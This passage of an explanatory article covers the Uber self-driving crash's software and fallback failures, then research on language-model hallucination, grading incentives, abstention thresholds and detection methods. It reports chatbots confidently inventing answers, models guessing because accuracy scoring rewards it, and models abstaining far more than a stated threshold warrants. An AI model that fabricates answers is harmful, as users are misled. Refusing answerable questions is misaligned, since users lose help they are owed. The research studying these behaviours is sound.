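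| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The label "other" meant an unknown object, so it worked much like a reject class. But the route-planning software still needed a prediction, and it predicted that every "other" object would stay where it was. It ignored these objects unless they were directly in the car's path.

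Each change of label also made the software discard the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. Those positions would have shown something moving across the road. Without them, the software predicted typical behaviour for the new label, which for a bicycle in a traffic lane meant travelling along the lane. The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. If it had done so throughout, it could have predicted her crossing from her movement, even though its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

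The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, because avoiding the collision would have required harder braking than its limits allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second to allow time for it to check the hazard or for the human operator to take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no warning when the delay began, and the car travelled about 19 metres further before the delay ended. Even then, the design did not allow hard braking just to soften an unavoidable impact. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

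The operator, who was meant to handle such cases, had been streaming a video on a phone. The operator looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which the NTSB considered probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The agency named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

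Research that the NTSB reviewed found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and worse when failures are rare. If a system rarely hands over to a person, that person may therefore have stopped paying attention by the time it does.

### Simpler controllers and safe stops

When no person can respond in time, a system can switch to a simpler controller that engineers can verify or test more thoroughly than the learned system. The Volvo had a similar backup, a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's software switched this system off when driving the car, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

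Volvo simulated the crash with its own system active, in 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate how well the system would have performed. Its brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. In the successful runs, slowing the car gave the woman time to walk out of its path.

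The remaining option is to stop. Under Arizona's rules, a car with nobody inside must reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a reasonably safe state such as a complete stop, if its driving system fails. Stopping is a good default on a quiet street, but it is dangerous in a fast lane, and a rocket such as Ariane 5 cannot do it at all. Something must also trigger the stop. In Tempe, the software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a fallback triggered only by a reported failure would never have started.

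Uber changed several of these rules after the crash. The software now kept an object's past positions when its label changed, so it could predict the path of a moving object of unknown type. It also allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and it could brake hard to soften a collision. Uber removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. It also moved its radar to other frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and put a second person in each test car. In Uber's simulation of the same crash with software from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

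## Language models: guessing or saying "I don't know"

A digit classifier has no output for "not a digit" unless a developer adds one. A language model can already answer "I don't know", because it can write any text, but it often writes something else. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example from November 2025, in which three chatbots were asked what "PGGB" stands for. Each invented an expansion, such as "Perfect Guard Group Buy", rather than asking for context or admitting it didn't know. Researchers call plausible but false statements like these hallucinations.

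An input can be unfamiliar to a language model because the prompt is unusual or because the model lacks the answer to an ordinary prompt. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first kind, in which a model trained to summarise news receives a cooking recipe. It also cites a model trained on BBC articles that often "summarised" CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". A question about a private person's birthday is of the second kind, since it has the same wording as one about Einstein's. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong dates when asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday.

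The two cases correspond to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of example prompts and responses. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) report in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that models tend to write nonsense when a prompt is unlike their fine-tuning data, and plausible falsehoods when a question goes beyond what they learned in pretraining. A detector for unusual prompts might therefore catch the recipe but would probably miss the birthday.

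### From writing answers to judging them

False statements in the training text can obviously teach a model falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining creates pressure towards false answers even when the text contains no errors and includes plenty of "I don't know" responses. They do this by turning the problem of writing answers into a classification problem, "is this response valid?":

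1. Divide all plausible responses into valid ones and errors.
2. Build a test in which half the responses are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random.
3. Use the language model as the classifier. A response counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors.

They prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid responses / number of errors) − δ

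The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's responses above the probability threshold and the share of training responses above it.

Suppose a model doesn't know someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No response lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's guesses are wrong 99.7% of the time.

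A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, which the theorem allows because δ would be large. If 90% of the training responses to birthday questions give a date and 10% are "I don't know", this model has a δ of 0.9. Pretraining pushes against a large δ because, whenever δ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all responses above the threshold by a suitable factor and then rescaling would lower the training loss. A model that matches the training proportions gives a date 90% of the time, and for a birthday it never saw, nearly all of those dates are wrong.

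### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler bound:

hallucination rate ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once

If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning uses Alan Turing's estimate that the share of a sample that occurs exactly once approximates the chance that the next draw will be something new. For example, if 200 of 1,000 birthday statements are about people mentioned only once, about 20% of further questions from the same source will be about people the training text never mentioned.

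The exact theorem subtracts δ and some terms that shrink as the training set and the number of possible wrong answers grow. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm whose error rate comes close to the bound, so nobody can raise the bound much within this setting. But the setting is artificial because each fact is random, independent of the others, and has only one wording, and the questions come from the same distribution as the training data.

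The bound is consistent with models rarely getting country capitals wrong, since capitals appear many times in training text. It does not explain the well-known problem of invented references to books and articles, because real references usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that those errors come from limitations of the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Their clearest example of such a limitation is an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", because both end in "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, it will get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time.

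### Right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

These results concern pretraining alone. Later stages of training can teach a model to abstain, and many methods reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists partly because developers judge models by accuracy. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was small.

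A comparison of two OpenAI models from 2025 shows the effect on a ranking. It uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

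When the prompt doesn't tell the models to guess, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt tells both to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy in the first test came from abstaining.

### Stating the penalty

The usual remedy is to subtract L points for a wrong answer and give 0 for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is above zero when

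p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

An equivalent scheme gives 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This is Chow's rule again, with a loss of 1 − t for abstaining. The table gives the threshold for four penalties and the average score for answering at two levels of confidence.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Score at 60% confidence | Score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
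| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With no penalty, every guess is worthwhile. With a penalty of 9, a model should abstain even when it is 80% sure.

Exams have long penalised wrong answers, but a model cannot adjust to a penalty that appears only in the grading software. Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold in ordinary prompts. Good behaviour under an open rubric may therefore not carry over to everyday use.

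Kalai and colleagues tested how the rubric affects a developer's incentives, using four leading models of early 2026. They gave each model a consistency check, in which it answers a SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it returns the first, and otherwise it writes "I don't know". When the rubric has no penalty for wrong answers, abstaining cannot help the score, so the model picks the better of its two answers. Each cell below gives the score without the check, then with it.

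| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Accuracy, "no penalty" stated | Net score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

Without a rubric, the check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would leave it out, even though it cuts GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14%. With a stated rubric, the check improves every score. The experiment shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but it does not test how much of the hallucination in finished models comes from developers optimizing for accuracy.

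At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so always abstaining would have scored higher. They mostly abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The wording of a prompt can make a model abstain more often. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated this effect from the effect of raising the threshold by testing twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the higher threshold also lowered abstention slightly.

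Poor self-knowledge is one possible reason, so Moon told the models how likely a given answer was to be correct. If the probability is 70%, for example, a model should give the answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to a supplied probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

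*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that several leading models almost never abstained, even when extreme penalties made frequent abstention the best strategy. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B does use its confidence to decide whether to answer, but with a low threshold. Without any stated rule, it kept answering until its confidence fell to about 39%. Models can also abstain too often, as in a test Moon cites where GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions although the stated threshold was only 10%.

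None of these models had been selected mainly by open-rubric scores, so the results do not show that better grading would fail. Moon tried training the behaviour directly, on a small scale. A 7-billion-parameter model learned when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, but at 0.3, which it had not been trained on, it answered 17% of questions, compared with 31% at the stricter 0.5. A version trained at four thresholds did better, answering fewer questions as the threshold rose (64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75). But when "Keep your reply to a few words" was added to the prompt, it answered 93% of questions at 0.75. It had learned to abstain in response to a particular prompt more than to apply a rule.

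### What fine-tuning teaches

Many fine-tuning examples contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Kang and colleagues studied what a model learns from these examples. It cannot easily learn each answer separately, but it can lower its training loss by giving the single best response for all of them, which they call an intelligent "blind guess". They predicted that the model would also give this response to any unfamiliar new question. This resembles the drift towards the optimal constant in image classifiers, except that here the constant depends only on the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples.

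The researchers used Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, and measured how unfamiliar each example was to it before fine-tuning. For each trivia question, they sampled 12 answers from the pretrained model and counted the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on data that differed only in the treatment of unfamiliar examples.

One copy of the model was trained with unfamiliar multiple-choice examples whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. As test questions became less familiar, its predictions approached 25% for each letter. Another copy was trained with unfamiliar examples whose answers were always B or C, and its predictions approached 50% for B and 50% for C.

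A language model trained to give the true answer to every trivia question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second copy, trained to respond "I don't know" to unfamiliar examples, increasingly gave that response instead. A third copy saw just as many "I don't know" responses in training, but they were attached to random examples, and it abstained equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. To teach a model to abstain selectively, a developer therefore has to match the refusals in the training data to the gaps in that particular model's knowledge.

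Rewards had a similar effect. In another experiment, a correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. When abstaining also earned −3, the model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions, since a random choice among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. When abstaining earned 0, which makes answering worthwhile only above 60% confidence, the model learned to abstain on those questions.

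*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues' theory names both missing knowledge and poor incentives as causes but does not separate the two empirically. Kang and colleagues, however, changed only the reward, starting each time from the same pretrained model, and the response to unfamiliar questions switched from guessing to abstaining. At least in that setting, missing knowledge explains why the model could not answer correctly, and the reward explains why it guessed.

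Developers often train a reward model to score responses to questions with no answer key, and these models can hallucinate too. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model learned to rate unfamiliar responses as correct when all the unfamiliar responses in its training data were correct, and as incorrect when they were all incorrect. They also found that overestimated rewards did more harm than underestimated ones when training a language model to write biographies and plot summaries, because high scores for unfamiliar claims train the model to write more of them.

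### Are false answers inevitable?

OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) disagree in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that a transformer must always generate a continuation and has no mechanism for withholding one. They conclude that different incentives can change the style of its output but cannot stop it from inventing facts where its training data is sparse.

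A transformer can abstain even though it always returns probabilities for a next token, because "I don't know" is also a possible continuation. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to write such phrases, but their more serious claim is that nothing inside it indicates *when* to write them. Their evidence is an external program that checks claims against a structured set of facts and blocks any answer that fails. It gave perfect results in their tests. This shows that a checker supplied with the facts can prevent false answers, but it leaves open whether a model has a usable signal of its own.

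*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof from computability theory, by Xu and others, that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every possible input. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because a model can fail to match the ground truth without stating a falsehood, for example by always writing "I don't know".

### The choice between answering and abstaining

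Researchers have looked inside models for the signal that Ackermann and Emanuilov consider missing. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (*The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, 2026) cite earlier work that found circuits for recognising names and other entities and traced some hallucinations to these circuits misfiring. They study how a model comes to answer despite internal signs that a question is unanswerable.

They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that lacked a definite answer or necessary information, mixed with answerable ones. Before the model wrote anything, they compared the logits of possible first tokens:

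margin = highest logit of any token that starts an answer − highest logit of any token that starts an abstention

A positive margin favours answering, and the margin's sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models contained information about which questions were answerable. But the margin was also positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

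Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so the margin is approximately the sum of the components' contributions. Nguyen and colleagues searched for the components that mattered most by learning which ones they could switch off without harming the decision. In the median model, this circuit contained about 5% of components. The ones that push the model towards answering were concentrated in earlier layers. The ones that push it towards abstaining mostly acted later, after a preference for answering had built up, and were often too weak to reverse it.

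Experiments that amplified components supported this account. Amplifying the components for abstention by up to three times reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying them a thousandfold did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions. Amplifying the components for answering tenfold almost eliminated refusals.

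Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small network to decide from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer. The network was right 81% of the time, 12 percentage points better than the sign of the margin, and it cut refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. So the circuit contained more information than the model used. But the study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, so it explains little about cases such as a birthday that is public but that the model never learned.

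### Unanswerable questions and wrong answers

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, compared two kinds of failure in five models on the same questions. The first is a wrong answer to a question that has a right one. The second is any answer to a question that should not be answered, for example because it rests on a false premise. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models for simple classifiers trained on two sources of information.

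| Source | Correct from wrong answers | Answerable from unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the output | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Internal state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

A model's confidence in its wording can help identify wrong answers, but it barely indicates whether the question was answerable, so a single confidence threshold misses many unanswerable questions.

The 0.97–0.99 overstates the strength of the internal signal. The unanswerable questions in this test came from different sources and were often philosophical, so a classifier using only their wording reached 0.87. Wagner also used 1,000 real questions from an internet forum, half of which rested on a false premise. There, the internal state carried a real but moderate signal, with classifiers using it reaching 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.59 for wording alone and 0.50 to 0.58 for output confidence.

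Simply asking a model to check premises worked poorly because the model challenged sound premises as readily as false ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. When Wagner gave the instruction only for questions that the internal classifier flagged, the share of justified challenges tripled.

### Detecting a hallucination

A common detection method, semantic entropy, asks the same question several times, groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "14 March" and "March 14th", and calculates the entropy over the groups. The chatbot that gave three different birthdays for Kalai would score log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The method assumes that invented answers vary, so it cannot detect a false answer that the model repeats every time. It also did badly at recognising unanswerable questions in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, with an average AUROC of 0.53.

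Detectors designed for image classifiers can work on text too, because choosing the next token is a classification with a very large number of classes. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted one that measures how far the features are from a decision boundary. For the most probable token and an alternative, the distance is

(logit of the top token − logit of the alternative) / length of the difference between their weight vectors

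A short distance means that a small change in the features would have produced a different token. The detector averages this distance over the most likely alternative tokens, adjusts for the size of the features, and then averages over the whole response. The table compares AUROC for detecting wrong answers to reasoning questions. Perplexity here measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own text.

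| Method | Llama 3B, common sense | Llama 3B, school maths | Qwen 7B, common sense | Qwen 7B, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, three samples | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Distance to boundary | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The distance score adds only about 2% to the time per token, whereas semantic entropy needs several complete responses. Reasoning is difficult for semantic entropy because correct solutions can differ a lot in their steps. Liu and colleagues say their method's advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where an answer is only a few tokens long, so the private birthday may be one of the harder cases for it.

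Earlier methods for detecting unusual prompts average the features of all the tokens in a prompt, which can hide what is unusual about it. In a toy example by Hofmann and colleagues, familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have tokens near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds average to (0, 0). Their method learns which tokens to give more weight before comparing a prompt with the training data. For a news summariser, it reduced FPR@95 from 27.8% with the best earlier method to 4.7%. For a translation model, FPR@95 fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%, so the method still accepted most unfamiliar text.

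### How often models guess today

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures knowledge and guessing separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software. Models answer without search or other tools, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grader sorts the answers into correct, partially correct, wrong and not attempted. The benchmark then reports three figures:

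- accuracy = correct / all questions
- net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

The net score uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth among 36 models when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. The best net score was 4.8. GPT-5 had one of the highest accuracies, 39%, but it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 81% of the questions it did not get right.

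Scores have risen enormously since. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026 that removed questions most models could already answer, has Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between those figures implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong, which leaves 9% for partial answers and abstentions. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly

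12 / (12 + 9) = 57%

Two Gemini 4 models share the lowest rate, 4%. When the model with the best overall record does not give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

This is possible because accuracy depends on how many answers a model has learned, while the hallucination rate depends on how often it answers the remaining questions wrongly instead of abstaining. Imagine a weak model that gets 20% of the questions right, 3% wrong and abstains on 77%. Its hallucination rate is 3/80, or about 4%, but its net score is only 17. Among real models, the very small LFM3-1.7B has the lowest rate after the Gemini models, at 8%. OpenAI gives a reason a small model can do well on this measure. A model that knows no Māori can safely decline every question in Māori, whereas one that knows some has to work out which questions it can answer.

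Which model is better depends on the penalty for an error. With a penalty of 9 per error, the top model would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, below the 0 for always abstaining. This comparison is a little unfair, because the prompt did not state such a penalty and the model might have abstained more if it had.

### The cost of refusing

Neither the hallucination rate nor a count of wrong answers includes the questions a model declined but could have answered correctly. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of questions. When the prompt told it to guess, it attempted nearly all of them, and its share of correct answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its answers to the other questions stayed the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, so most of those refusals were reasonable.

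The models in Moon's experiment abstained far too often. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 0.5, they answered only 7% of questions and got 82% of those right. In an alternative method, Moon let the models answer freely, asked them whether each answer was true, and converted their replies into calibrated probabilities. A separate program then kept the 46% of answers with a probability above 0.5, and 71% of those were right. With 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, the first method scored 0.525 per question and the second 0.592. Perfect selection would have scored 0.737.

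Calibrating that program requires questions with known answers that resemble the ones it will be asked. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another at a threshold of 0.75, it did worse than always abstaining.

Separate thresholds for the two kinds of failure can also reduce unnecessary refusals. Wagner set limits of 15% on answering unanswerable questions and 50% on wrong answers. To stay within both limits using output confidence alone, an 8-billion-parameter model had to withhold 69% of its correct answers. With a second threshold, based on the internal signal of answerability, it withheld 25% of them.
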